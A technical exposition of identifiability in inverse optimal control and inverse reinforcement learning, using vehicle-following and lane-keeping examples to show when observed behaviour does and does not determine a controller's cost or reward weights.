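Let x1 be a car's distance error along the road and x2 its offset from the centre of the lane. Suppose the car directly controls the rate at which each changes, so x1' = u1 and x2' = u2, and that it follows the law u1 = -x1, u2 = -2x2. Here KB is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, and its eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. Jameson and Kreindler's construction gives R = diag(r1, r2) for any positive r1 and r2. There are as many controls as states, so Y must be zero, and Q = diag(r1, 4r2). The cost is

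r1(x1² + u1²) + r2(4x2² + u2²)

These are two separate problems added together. Multiplying either bracket by a positive number does not change which controls minimise it, just as rescaling an entire cost does not. With r1 = 1,000 and r2 = 1, the squared distance error has 250 times the weight of the squared lane offset. With r1 = 1 and r2 = 1,000, the squared lane offset has 4,000 times the weight of the squared distance error. The car drives identically in both cases, so even perfect records of its driving could not distinguish them.

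Even if Q and R are known to be diagonal and the scale is fixed, the observer cannot recover all the weights from K. Three weights remain unknown and K has four entries, but two of those entries are zeros, which give no information about how the cost weights one channel relative to the other.

This ambiguity is more serious than the free cross term in car following. By the completed square, departing from the law adds the integral of r1(u1 + x1)² + r2(u2 + 2x2)² to the cost. Whether the car would delay correcting its distance or its lane position, if it had to delay one, depends entirely on r1/r2. This is the kind of priority an auditor wants to identify, but the car's behaviour doesn't reveal it as long as the car can correct both errors at once. It could show if a constraint, such as limited tyre grip, forced a trade-off between the controls.

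Real steering and braking affect each other, which narrows the range of possible ratios r1/r2 but may not determine the ratio. Suppose the lane offset also feeds into the distance error, so that x1' = x2 + u1, and the law is the same as before. The construction now gives a Q with rows (r1, -r1) and (-r1, 4r2), which is positive semidefinite only if r1 is at most 4r2. An observer can therefore rule out ratios above 4, but every positive ratio up to 4 still fits.

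If the law is u1 = -x1, u2 = -x2, the gains are equal, so the eigenvalues coincide and every positive definite R works, with Q = R. The cost may then include products such as x1x2 and u1u2, and the set of consistent costs has three dimensions instead of two.

### Controllers that act in steps

Digital controllers act at intervals, and observers usually have samples instead of continuous records. Zhang and Ringh proved the corresponding result for a system that moves from x to Ax + Bu plus random noise at each step. They assume that the system is controllable, that A is invertible, that no control duplicates another, that every motion of the state affects the cost, and that R is the identity. A different Q then gives the same behaviour if and only if there are nonzero symmetric matrices ΔP and ΔQ with

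BᵀΔP = 0 and AᵀΔPA - ΔP + ΔQ = 0

for which P + ΔP and Q + ΔQ are still positive semidefinite. ΔP plays the part of Y. The extra penalty xᵀΔQx equals the value of xᵀΔPx now minus its value at the next step, apart from noise, so in a sum over many steps everything cancels except the two ends. The noise contributes only a constant, which the controller cannot influence.

If there are fewer controls than states, no positive definite Q is identifiable. The proof adds a small multiple of vvᵀ to P, where v is a direction that the control does not reach directly (Bᵀv = 0). A small enough multiple keeps P and Q positive definite, and controllability guarantees that Q changes. If there are as many controls as states, B is invertible, so ΔP must be zero and Q is unique.

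That uniqueness depends on fixing R in advance. For the two-channel car, setting r1 = r2 = 1 would assume the relative weight of the two channels, which is what an auditor wants to find out.

Zhang and Ringh's example of a speed that changes a position has a simple reading. Their alternative cost, with weight α on squared speed and a matching cross term, equals

(1 - α)(position now)² + α(position at the next step)²

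Penalising each position one step later changes only the terms at the ends of the sum over a long run, so any α from 0 to 1 gives the same law. With α = 1, the cost penalises only the next position, but its matrix has equal weights on speed and position. The law for a penalty on position alone therefore fits more than one Q in discrete time, although in continuous time, where there is no next step, it was the exceptional case with a unique Q.

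### What all the consistent costs agree on

K is identifiable by assumption, so the return difference 1 + K(iωI - A)⁻¹B, which contains only K and the dynamics, is identifiable too. With one control, the identity behind Kalman's test then makes g\*Qg/r identifiable at every frequency. This ratio is the average state penalty, per unit of control penalty, when the control makes the system oscillate steadily. For the following car, the free cross term cancels and the ratio is 2/ω² + 1/ω⁴, or 3 at 1 radian per second.

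Identifying individual weights requires more assumptions. For the acceleration-controlled car, every consistent cost with constant weights and no cross term between state and control has q1/r = 1 and q2/r = 2. Under the same conditions, the jerk-controlled car has q1/r = 1 and q3/r = 3, but q2/r is determined only if the x1x3 term is fixed, and it equals 3 if Q is diagonal. For the two separate channels, q1/r1 = 1 and q2/r2 = 4 are identifiable, but the ratios between weights in different channels are not.

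The analysis so far excludes cross terms between state and control. If the cost can include them, every linear law is optimal for some cost, and many more costs fit a given law. Any positive definite R and any symmetric P are then possible, because the cross term can make up any difference between BᵀP and RK, which otherwise have to be equal. Even excluding costs that can be negative, the set of costs for a system with four states and two controls has 13 free dimensions instead of 5. *Optimality of linear control systems* (Kreindler and Jameson, 1972) also allows derivatives of the control in the cost, which makes every sufficiently smooth linear controller optimal for some cost, including controllers with internal memory.

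So far, the observer has also been assumed to know the dynamics. In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) try to estimate A, B, Q and R together from a single recorded trajectory. They call two sets of estimates equivalent if they produce indistinguishable trajectories, and they aim to find any one of the equivalent sets. Their convergence guarantee therefore means that the algorithm reliably finds an explanation of the behaviour, though not necessarily the true one. If the controller never minimised a quadratic cost, the method is meant to return the closest approximation that does.

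If the dynamics are unknown, the records may not determine even the ratios that were identifiable for the following car. Suppose an older cruise-control system inside the car already does half the correcting, and new commands have half their usual effect, so that x2' = -0.5x1 - x2 + 0.5u. Minimising 3x1² + 8x2² + u² for this car gives u = -x1 - 2x2, the same law as before, and the gap closes along the same path. Records of the state and the commands under this law fit both cars equally well, although q1/r is 1 for the original car and 3 for this one.

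## Assumptions and data that make the weights unique

An analyst who wants a single answer can allow fewer kinds of cost function or collect data that rule out more candidates. The first option is easier because it requires no new observations.

### Restricting the form of the cost

For the following car, set R = 1, which only fixes the scale, and require Q to be diagonal, so that the cost penalises the gap error x1 and the closing speed x2 separately. The formulas for the gains then invert to

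q1 = k1², q2 = k2² - 2k1

Gains of (1, 2) fit only one pair of weights, 1 and 2. The jerk-controlled car's gains also determine its weights uniquely, with q1 = k1², q2 = k2² - 2k1k3 and q3 = k3² - 2k2.

Now suppose designers may also penalise x1 + x2, the gap error predicted for one second ahead, so that the cost is

w1x1² + w2x2² + w3(x1 + x2)² + u²

The plain car has weights (1, 2, 0) on the present gap, the closing speed and the predicted gap. The anticipating car has weights (0, 1, 1), so its designer put no weight on the present gap. These weights give the costs with c = 0 and c = 1 from the previous section, which differ only by the total-derivative term 2x1x2. Both cars use the same control law, u = -x1 - 2x2.

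An analyst who fits a diagonal Q to the anticipating car's commands gets weights of 1 and 2. The fitted cost reproduces every command exactly, but these are the plain car's weights. The fit is unique because the analyst left the predicted gap off the list of possible cost terms.

Any law of this car constrains only the total weight on x1² and the total weight on x2². The predicted gap adds equally to both, so gains of (1, 2) require w1 + w3 = 1 and w2 + w3 = 2. The answer then depends on which features the analyst allows:

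| Features allowed | Weights that produce u = -x1 - 2x2 |
|---|---|
| gap, closing speed | 1 and 2 |
| closing speed, predicted gap | 1 and 1 |
| gap, predicted gap | none, unless the gap has a weight of -1 |
| all three | 1 - w, 2 - w and w, for any w from 0 to 1 |

The perfect fit is no evidence for the diagonal form, because two weights can match two gains whatever the designer had in mind, unless one of the weights comes out negative. The stricter assumption that the cost penalised only the gap can be tested. It requires k2² to equal 2k1, and gains of (1, 2) refute that. With more controls, the diagonal form also becomes testable. A system with four states and two controls has eight gains, but diagonal Q and R provide only five ratios to match them. A poor fit would show that at least one assumption is wrong, but a good fit would not exclude other lists of features that fit equally well.

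Some methods allow a wide class of cost functions and use a rule to choose one that is consistent with the behaviour. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* proposes taking the Q with the smallest condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, because such matrices behave better in computation. This ratio is 2 for the plain car's Q and 6.9 for the anticipating car's. The rule returns diag(1, 2) for both cars, which happens to be correct for the plain car but is wrong for the anticipating car.

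### How a deadline adds information

If the car has to do its correcting within a fixed time T, its gain changes as the deadline approaches, and the observer sees a whole sequence of gains. Let Q have rows (q1, c) and (c, q2), with R = 1. Solving the time-varying Riccati equation for the weights gives, at every moment,

- q1 = k1² - (k1k2)' + k1''
- q2 = k2² - 2k1 - k2'
- c = k1k2 - k1' - p1

When the gains are constant, the primed terms are zero and the formulas for q1 and q2 reduce to the diagonal ones. The remaining unknown is p1, the upper-left entry of P, which cannot be determined without a deadline. With a deadline, P at time T equals F, the matrix of penalties on the final state. An analyst who knows the penalty on the final gap error therefore knows p1 at time T and can calculate c from the gains.

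If neither car has a penalty on the final state, their gains develop like this:

| Time left | Plain car | Anticipating car |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | (1.00, 2.00) | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 3 s | (0.93, 1.95) | (0.98, 1.99) |
| 1 s | (0.34, 1.41) | (0.81, 1.71) |
| 0.5 s | (0.11, 0.89) | (0.52, 1.07) |

Five seconds before the deadline, the cars behave almost identically, but in the last second they are easy to tell apart. With half a second left, the plain car barely reacts to a gap error, because braking takes time to change the gap. The anticipating car reacts almost five times as strongly, because any change in closing speed immediately changes the predicted gap.

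All this depends on knowing the final penalty. If a penalty of x1² at time T is added to the plain car's cost, the two cars drive identically from start to finish. Over a fixed time, 2x1x2 has the same effect as that penalty, so the gains determine only the sum of c and the penalty on the final gap error. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* shows that this holds in general when R is the identity. If the final penalty is unknown, a task with a deadline leaves the same family of possible Qs as a task without an end, except for those that would require a negative final penalty.

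The paper also proves that each Q in the family goes with exactly one final penalty, so either one determines the other. The difference between two Qs in the family always has both positive and negative eigenvalues, so no member assigns a higher cost than another in every state. For instance, when the car is too close, the anticipating car's cost is higher than the plain car's if the car is still closing in, and lower if it is already falling back.

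### What the analyst has to know beforehand

Much of the work on fixed-length tasks assumes that R is known. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* works out what other combinations of prior knowledge are sufficient, for known dynamics and a gain K(t) known at every moment:

| Known beforehand | What K(t) then determines | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| R and the final penalty | Q | controllable system |
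| R and Q | the final penalty | controllable system |
| Q and the final penalty | R | no fixed combination of the controls is zero throughout |
| R alone | generally neither Q nor the final penalty | |

The condition for recovering R is necessary and sufficient. Meeting it often takes little data, since a single moment at which K(t) has full row rank is enough. The paper also covers the case where the analyst knows only the final penalty F. At the final time T, RK(T) = BᵀF, so if K(T) has full row rank, the last gain alone determines R, and Q then follows from the rest of the record.

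In the previous section's example of two separate channels, a deadline without a final penalty does not help to find r1/r2, the relative weight of the two controls, because the cost is still the sum of two unrelated problems. If the final penalty is x1² + x2² and the analyst knows this, the gains at the deadline are 1/r1 and 1/r2, which gives the ratio immediately because the known penalty puts both channels on the same scale. However, it seems unlikely that an auditor would know the final penalty without also being told the rest of the cost.

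A weaker assumption ties the final penalty to Q. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (Zhang and Ringh, 2022) sets the final penalty equal to the penalty at every other step, and R equal to the identity. It proves that the sequence of closed-loop matrices, which describe how the controlled system moves from one step to the next, then determines Q. The system must be controllable, with an invertible A and no redundant control, and the longest task must cover at least n + 1 time points.

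The uniqueness result allows Q to contain negative penalties, provided the control problem still has a solution. It therefore doesn't depend on the ban on negative penalties that narrowed the set of consistent costs in earlier examples. The result also covers linear terms in the cost, a constant drift in the dynamics and tasks of varying length. The starting states have to vary in every direction, because if the system never moves in some direction, its behaviour gives no information about the gain in that direction.

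### When the target is unknown too

In all the examples so far, the analyst knew the controller's target. A real observer of a following car does not know what gap the car is trying to keep, and has to estimate it along with the weights. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for fixed-length tasks in discrete time. The cost penalises the state's deviation from a fixed target d, with the same penalty at the final step as at the others.

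The target appears in the optimal law only as a constant offset, separate from the gain, so one can find the weights first and then the target. But the offset depends only on the parts of the target that carry weight. If a car's cost function gives no weight to closing speed, its designer could have set any target for closing speed without affecting the driving. Li and colleagues therefore recover the target d only if it has no component to which Q gives zero weight.

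Their main theorem states that Q and R are determined up to a common scale. It assumes starting states that are varied enough to separate the gain from the offset, a task of sufficient length, and a matrix BR⁻¹Bᵀ + Q that is positive definite and does not commute with A. (Two matrices commute if the order in which they are multiplied makes no difference.)

These conditions are not quite sufficient. Suppose the car-following model, in discrete time, has a second control that acts on the lane offset as the first acts on the gap, and each half has state weights of 1 and 2 and a control weight of 1. This system meets every condition in the theorem, but multiplying all the lateral weights by 1,000 leaves every command unchanged, so the commands do not determine Q and R up to a common scale. The theorem must also exclude systems made up of independent parts. This matters for vehicles because simple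 models often treat steering and speed as independent.

### When the dynamics are unknown too

The previous section ended with two cars, one with an older cruise-control system, that an analyst could not tell apart using records of states and commands. Such records reveal the gain K and the closed-loop matrix A - BK. If K never changes, the analyst can alter B and then alter A to keep A - BK the same.

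A deadline also helps tell the two cars apart, because K changes while A and B stay the same, and one change in the gain is enough. Suppose the command weakens to u = -0.34x1 - 1.41x2 as the deadline approaches. The ordinary car accelerates at exactly that rate. The car with the older system inside accelerates at -0.67x1 - 1.70x2, because half of its correcting does not depend on the command.

Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, turn this idea into a theorem about recovering A, B, Q, R and the final penalty together. They define three numbers that an analyst can estimate from the data:

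- c_X measures how varied the recorded states are at the least informative moment of the task.
- c_AB measures how much the gain varies over time. With a single control, it is positive whenever the gain is not constant. With several, the variation has to involve every combination of the controls.
- c_QRH measures how strongly a small change in the weights, with the scale held fixed, would violate the conditions for optimality.

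If all three are positive, the dynamics and the weights are unique. The theorem requires the final penalty to be a known multiple of Q. In the car-following example, the gains determine q1, multiplying q1 by the known factor gives the penalty on the final gap error, and c follows. If the final penalty can be anything, Yu and Ni prove that the ambiguity returns whenever there are fewer controls than states and Q is positive definite.

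The third index is zero for the car with independent longitudinal and lateral controls. Raising all the weights of one half and lowering those of the other changes neither the control law nor the scale, so the new weights still satisfy every optimality condition. An analyst who computed c_QRH for that car would see that the trade-off between the two halves cannot be determined from the data.

### Controllers that keep replanning

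An automated vehicle rarely has a fixed deadline. Under receding-horizon control, the end of the plan keeps moving later. The gain changes over time within each plan, but the observer sees only the first gain, so the record contains only one row of the table of the two cars' gains. If the plain and the anticipating car each plan five seconds ahead, with no special penalty on the end of the plan, both always drive with gains of about (1, 2). If they plan one second ahead, the plain car always uses (0.34, 1.41) and the anticipating car always uses (0.81, 1.71).

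This is why at most mn parameters can be recovered for a cost without linear terms, as Jin and colleagues prove. A short record imposes another limit, since K recorded actions of m numbers each can determine at most Km parameters.

Staying within both limits does not guarantee unique weights, so the paper also gives an exact test. The test treats the rest of each plan, which the controller computed but never carried out, as further unknowns. The optimality conditions become a system of polynomial equations in the weights and the unseen actions. If the system has finitely many solutions, software can list them all, and the weights are identifiable if exactly one solution gives an admissible cost. The test assumes that the analyst knows the dynamics and the length of the plan.

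When Q and R are known and only the linear terms are missing, one exact observation provides all the information that behaviour can give about them, because linear terms shift every action by the same amount. This shift consists of m numbers, while the linear terms on states and controls have n + m coefficients, so the coefficients can never all be recovered. However, any set of coefficients that matches one observed action predicts the controller's action correctly in every state.

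### Which observations add something

Jin and colleagues prove that when Q or R is unknown, observing a new state adds nothing if it lies in the affine hull of the earlier ones, which is the whole line through two points, the whole plane through three, and so on. This is because the control law is linear apart from a constant offset, so any two costs that give the same actions at two states also give the same actions everywhere on the line through them. If the cost has no linear terms, the zero state can also be counted among the earlier states when forming the hull.

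A long recording can therefore provide very little information about the gains. Suppose the following car starts one metre too close while falling back at 1 m/s. With gains of (1, 2), the gap error shrinks as e⁻ᵗ and the closing speed is always its negative. Every state of the manoeuvre then lies on one line through zero, and the recording establishes only that k2 - k1 = 1. Gains of (2, 3) fit it perfectly too. Under the diagonal form, they correspond to weights of 4 and 5 instead of 1 and 2, so the data do not determine the weights even though the assumption about the cost is correct.

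The same proof shows that all costs matching the recorded actions predict the same action at any state in the hull, even if the costs themselves differ. Outside the hull, the prediction error is at most the distance from the hull multiplied by the size of the difference between the true and inferred gain matrices. For a car one metre too close at matched speed, gains of (1, 2) give braking of 1 m/s² and gains of (2, 3) give 2 m/s², so the error of 1 m/s² equals the bound. An analyst needs some outside limit on the true gain to calculate this bound, because the formula includes that gain.

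These guarantees hold only while the length of the plan stays the same. In the experiment described in the opening section, Jin and colleagues cut the plan from ten steps to four or two. The analyst knew that R was 0.05 and had to infer Q, whose true rows were (2, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.8). The record contained eight states, but any two that are not multiples of each other span the plane, so without noise the other six added no information.

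Besides the fitted law and the cost inferred with the correct model of replanning, the authors tried a third method. It inferred a cost on the false assumption that the eight actions came from a single plan with a fixed end. These were the mean errors in the predicted action:

| Method | 4 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps, 5% noise | 2 steps, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted law | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |
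| Cost, assuming a single plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Cost, assuming replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

The fitted law fails because it has no plan that can be shortened. The Q inferred under replanning differed from the true Q by 0.24 (the square root of the summed squared differences between entries), so we should expect some errors. Two costs can give the same first action for a ten-step plan but different first actions for a two-step plan, just as the plain and anticipating cars act the same with five seconds left but differently with one second left.

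With exact data, the method that assumed a single plan could not reproduce the recorded actions, which showed that the planning model was wrong. With 5 per cent noise, it predicted about as well as the correct model, so that much noise was enough to hide the mistake. The experiment used one system, one recorded run and noise in the actions only, and more runs are needed to know how typical these figures are.

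### Noise and near-ambiguity

Even when the weights are unique, noise can keep an estimate from converging to them. If a sensor measures the gap with a standard error of half a metre, the squared gap error comes out 0.25 m² too large on average, and recording more manoeuvres doesn't reduce that bias.

Zhang and Ringh's estimator finds the cost whose optimality conditions the recorded manoeuvres violate least, after subtracting the violation that measurement noise alone would cause. They drop a constraint that makes the exact problem hard to solve and prove that the true cost is still the only solution. The resulting problem is convex, so standard software can find its global optimum. The estimate converges to the true cost as the number of manoeuvres grows, but the analyst must know the covariance of the noise in both the measurements and the motion itself. Li and colleagues need less prior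 information about the noise for their tracking problem, and they bound the relative error in terms of the amount of data and the signal-to-noise ratio.

Convergence can be very slow when a different cost produces almost the same behaviour. The diagonal formulas show this. With gains of (1, 2), a 1 per cent error in k2 changes the estimated weight on closing speed by 4 per cent. With gains of (1, 1.45), that weight is only about 0.1, because it is the small difference between k2² and 2k1. The same 1 per cent error changes it by about 40 per cent, and a 2.5 per cent error can reduce it to zero. An auditor might then report that a car's controller places no weight on closing speed, or some weight, depending on a measurement error too small to notice on the road.

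Yu and Ni build this sensitivity into their error bounds. Their method estimates K(t) and A - BK(t) from noisy samples, calculates A and B, and then solves a convex problem for the weights. Each stage's error bound depends on one index (c_X for the gain, c_AB for the dynamics and c_QRH for the weights) and grows without limit as that index approaches zero. They show that the whole procedure is consistent. If c_AB is small, they suggest using only the part of the record in which the gain changes, or combining records with different deadlines or final penalties.

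It can be hard to get good values of c_X and c_AB at the same time. In a ten-second task, the following car's gain hardly changes until the last few seconds. By then, a car that started one metre too close has an error of about a millimetre, so the most informative gains are the hardest to measure. Shorter tasks are more informative because the gain starts to change while there is still an error to correct.

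Suppose an analyst knows there is no final penalty, knows q1 and q2, and can measure the gap gain to within 0.01. Three seconds before the deadline, the plain and the anticipating car differ in that gain by 0.05. Since c is 0 for one and 1 for the other, the analyst can estimate c to within about 0.2. Five seconds before the deadline, the difference is only 0.002, so the error in c is about 5, which is larger than the whole range of values that avoid negative penalties (-1.41 to 1.41). A car that always plans five seconds ahead never gets closer to the end of its plan, so estimating its c to within 0.2 would require a gain measurement about 25 times as precise. That takes roughly 600 times as much data if the errors are independent.

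## General reward functions and changed environments

The costs so far were quadratic and the dynamics linear, but some of a vehicle's decisions, such as whether to overtake, fit neither description. Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in state s, the controller picks an action a, and the system moves to a next state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. The controller receives a reward f(s, a), which works like a negative cost. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy replaces the feedback law and gives the probability of each action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring f from the policy.

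### Why random behaviour reveals more

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one action is normally strictly best in each state, so the optimal policy is deterministic. Observing such a policy shows which action is best but not how much better it is than the others. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any observed behaviour. Excluding constant rewards hardly helps, because a reward of 1 for whatever the controller does and 0 for everything else also fits, just as the cost (u + Kx)² fitted every linear law.

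Many methods therefore assume that the controller sometimes picks inferior actions, and picks them less often the worse they are. In the most common version, the controller maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Its action probabilities are then

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) - V(s))/λ)

V(s) is the highest expected total, including the entropy bonus, that the controller can get from state s. Q(s, a) is the expected total if it starts with action a, and equals f(s, a) + γE[V(s')]. If the controller brakes four times as often as it holds its speed in state s, Q must be higher for braking by λ log 4, or about 1.39λ.

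Economists derive the same formula by assuming instead that the decision-maker always picks the best action, but that its rewards include random shocks the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models produce identical probabilities when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, so an observer cannot tell them apart from any record of behaviour.

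The randomness can resolve an ambiguity that seemed unresolvable in the linear case. For the car with separate distance and lane controls, departing from the law adds r1(u1 + x1)² + r2(u2 + 2x2)² to the cost. Under the entropy rule, the commands scatter around the law with variance λ/(2r1) for u1 and λ/(2r2) for u2. Dividing the second variance by the first gives r1/r2, which the law alone does not determine. This works only if the scatter comes from the entropy rule. Software that always issues the best command produces no scatter, and scatter from a noisy sensor carries no information about r1/r2.

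### One free number per state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains unknown under the entropy rule. They assume that the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ. Their Theorem 1 states that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its value function V:

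f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) - γE[v(s')]

Rearranging the formula for π shows that no other reward is possible. It remains to check that this f really does have the value function v. Under the entropy rule, V must satisfy

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

where the sum runs over the actions. If V = v, the definition of f makes Q(s, a) equal to λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Each term of the sum is then π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ), and since the probabilities add up to one, the right-hand side is v(s). So v solves the equation. Cao and colleagues prove that it is the only solution by looking at the states where two supposed solutions differ most. Discounting shrinks any such difference from one step to the next, so it must be zero.

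Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the policy supplies only n(k - 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves n free numbers, one per state.

A very crude driving model illustrates this freedom. A car is either close to the vehicle ahead or well clear of it. Braking always leaves it clear at the next step, and holding speed always leaves it close. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, suppose the car brakes 80 per cent of the time in both states. One reward that produces this policy adds 1.39 for braking and ignores the distance. Another subtracts 1.54 for being close and ignores the action. Cars with these two rewards drive identically, but an auditor would describe the first as having a habit of braking and the second as aiming to keep its distance.

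Any two consistent rewards differ by φ(s) - γE[φ(s')] for some function φ. This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 (with the opposite sign for φ) as a way to change a reward without changing the optimal policy. Over a long run, the discounted differences cancel except for φ at the starting state, which the controller cannot influence. The total-derivative terms of the quadratic problem are the special case with no discounting and a quadratic φ. There, banning cross terms between state and control limited φ to functions whose rate of change did not depend on the control. A general reward can depend on state and action in any way, so every φ is allowed.

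Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward depend on the next state as well, which adds another ambiguity. If an action leads to a near miss 1 per cent of the time, a penalty of 100 for the near miss has the same expected value as a penalty of 1 for the action itself, so both produce the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that under the entropy rule, potential shaping and this kind of redistribution account for all the remaining ambiguity. The same holds for Boltzmann-rational behaviour, a related model in which the controller plans as if it will act optimally but then chooses at random, favouring better actions.

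Cao and colleagues prove their general theorems for finitely many states and actions, but speeds and steering angles vary continuously. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to continuous spaces for tasks of fixed length. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, it shows that a direction in the space of weights is invisible if no choice of action changes the expected total of the corresponding combination of features. The invisible directions are the same whatever the true weights are, so an analyst can find them before knowing anything about the controller's priorities. If there are none, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Errors in directions that hardly affect behaviour add little to this measure, so it can be small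 even when one of those errors is large.

### The same reward in two environments

The observed policy mixes what the controller wants now with what it expects later. A different discount factor or different dynamics changes the mixture. If the reward itself stays the same, Theorem 1 gives two expressions for it, and equating them yields

λ log π(a|s) - λ log π̃(a|s) = γE[v(s')] - v(s) - γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')] + ṽ(s)

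where the tilde marks the second environment. The left-hand side is known. There are nk such equations, one for each state and action, but only 2n unknowns, the values of v and ṽ. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if no shaping term, other than a constant, could arise in both. Their Theorem 2 says that two policies from such a pair determine the reward up to a constant. Nobody can do better from behaviour alone, because adding a constant to the reward never changes the policy.

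The two rewards in the crude driving model separate as soon as something changes:

| Conditions | Braking, if the car gets a reward for braking | Braking, if it pays a penalty for being close |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 80% | 80% |
| γ = 0.5 | 80% | 68% |
| γ = 0.9, brakes work half the time | 80% | 67% |

Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on a random problem with ten states and five actions. Starting from six random guesses, they fitted a reward to the optimal policy for a discount factor of γ = 0.95. Every fit reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but the rewards were wrong. When they also required the reward to reproduce the optimal policy for γ = 0.25, all six fits came close to the true reward, apart from a constant. The remaining errors, which they attribute to the optimisation, were about ten times smaller than before. The test used exact policies and two very different discount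 factors. They warn that the equations can be nearly degenerate, in which case small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the reward.

A single environment can be enough to identify the reward if the analyst restricts the form it can take. Cao and colleagues show that a known terminal reward and a deadline can determine a reward that does not change over time, much as a deadline helped with quadratic costs. They also give conditions under which only one reward that depends on the state alone, up to a constant, can explain the behaviour. The crude driving model meets these conditions, and that reward is the penalty for being close. An analyst who assumed that rewards depend only on the state would therefore report that the car is penalised for being close, even if it is rewarded for braking.

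### Discounting and drag in car following

The following car from the earlier sections, with its cost x1² + 2cx1x2 + 2x2² + u², can be used to check these results by hand. Without discounting, every value of c leads to the law u = -x1 - 2x2. Now let a cost t seconds ahead count e⁻ᵈᵗ times as much as one now, where d is the discount rate. The term 2cx1x2 is still the rate of change of cx1², but it no longer integrates to a function of the endpoints. Integrating by parts gives

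∫ e⁻ᵈᵗ 2cx1x2 dt = -cx1(0)² + cd ∫ e⁻ᵈᵗ x1² dt

The car cannot influence the first term. The second acts as an extra weight of cd on the gap error, so c now affects the gains:

| c | No discounting | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | (1.00, 2.00) | (0.85, 1.88) | (0.37, 1.43) |
| 0 | (1.00, 2.00) | (0.90, 1.90) | (0.61, 1.56) |
| 1 | (1.00, 2.00) | (0.95, 1.93) | (0.80, 1.66) |

One discount rate is still not enough. Solving the discounted Riccati equation for the weights, with R = 1, gives

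- q1 + cd = k1² + dk1(k2 + d)
- q2 = k2² + dk2 - 2k1

The gains at d = 0.5 determine only the sum q1 + 0.5c, so the car with c = 1 drives exactly like one with a gap weight of 1.5 and no cross term. Gains at two known rates give two such sums, whose difference determines c. Cao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a one-dimensional linear system with noise, where two different discount rates are always enough to identify a quadratic reward up to a constant.

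The precision of the estimate of c depends on how strongly the controller discounts future costs. Suppose the analyst knows q1 and q2 and can measure the gap gain to within 0.01. At d = 0.1, a cost ten seconds ahead still counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one, and the error in c is about 0.2. At d = 0.5, the error is about 0.05.

Changing the dynamics is easier for an outside observer than changing a discount rate, which is set in the software, but it may reveal nothing more about the cost function. With no discounting and with drag added, so that x2' = -0.5x2 + u, the optimal law becomes u = -x1 - 1.56x2 for every value of c. As with the heavy load, the cross term cannot be detected from behaviour because x1' = x2 still holds. Relative speed is by definition the rate at which the gap changes, so no change of load, brakes or road surface can alter that equation. In Cao and colleagues'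 terms, the function x1² produces the same shaping term in both environments, so the pair is not value-distinguishing.

For the jerk-controlled car, this hides the weight on relative speed, which an auditor would care about more. That weight could be anything from 0 to about 6.46 because of the product x1x2, whose rate of change depends only on x1' = x2 and x2' = x3. Both equations again hold by definition. Making the car's acceleration respond more slowly to commands would change the control law, but in the same way for every weight in that range.

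### Does the ambiguity matter if the behaviour is the same?

As long as nothing changes, equivalent rewards are harmless because they lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that, under the random-choice models, all rewards consistent with the observed policy also rank every possible policy in the same order, including policies that the controller would never follow. Someone who only wants to imitate the controller in the same environment can use any of these rewards.

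If the controller always picks the best action, the reward functions consistent with its behaviour all have the same best actions, but they usually rank the other actions differently. This matters to an auditor who wants to know which of two mistakes is worse under the controller's reward function.

| Assumed behaviour | Use in the same environment | Use after a change of dynamics or discounting |
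|---|---|---|
| Random, favouring better actions | all policies ranked correctly | best policy may be wrong |
| Always optimal | best policy correct, other rankings mostly open | best policy may be wrong |

The reply to the objection is that people usually want the reward in order to predict behaviour under new conditions. Cao and colleagues trace this point to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that decision rules estimated under one government policy are unreliable under another, because people adapt them. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been high for so long that researchers could not use past data to predict the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could make most Danes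 better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such a prediction can go wrong if several sets of preferences fit the data equally well.

The near-miss example shows how this could happen with a vehicle. On a dry road, the penalty of 100 for a near miss and the penalty of 1 for the action are equivalent. On ice, where the same action leads to a near miss 10 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 10 under the first reward and still 1 under the second. Only a car with the first reward would become much more cautious.

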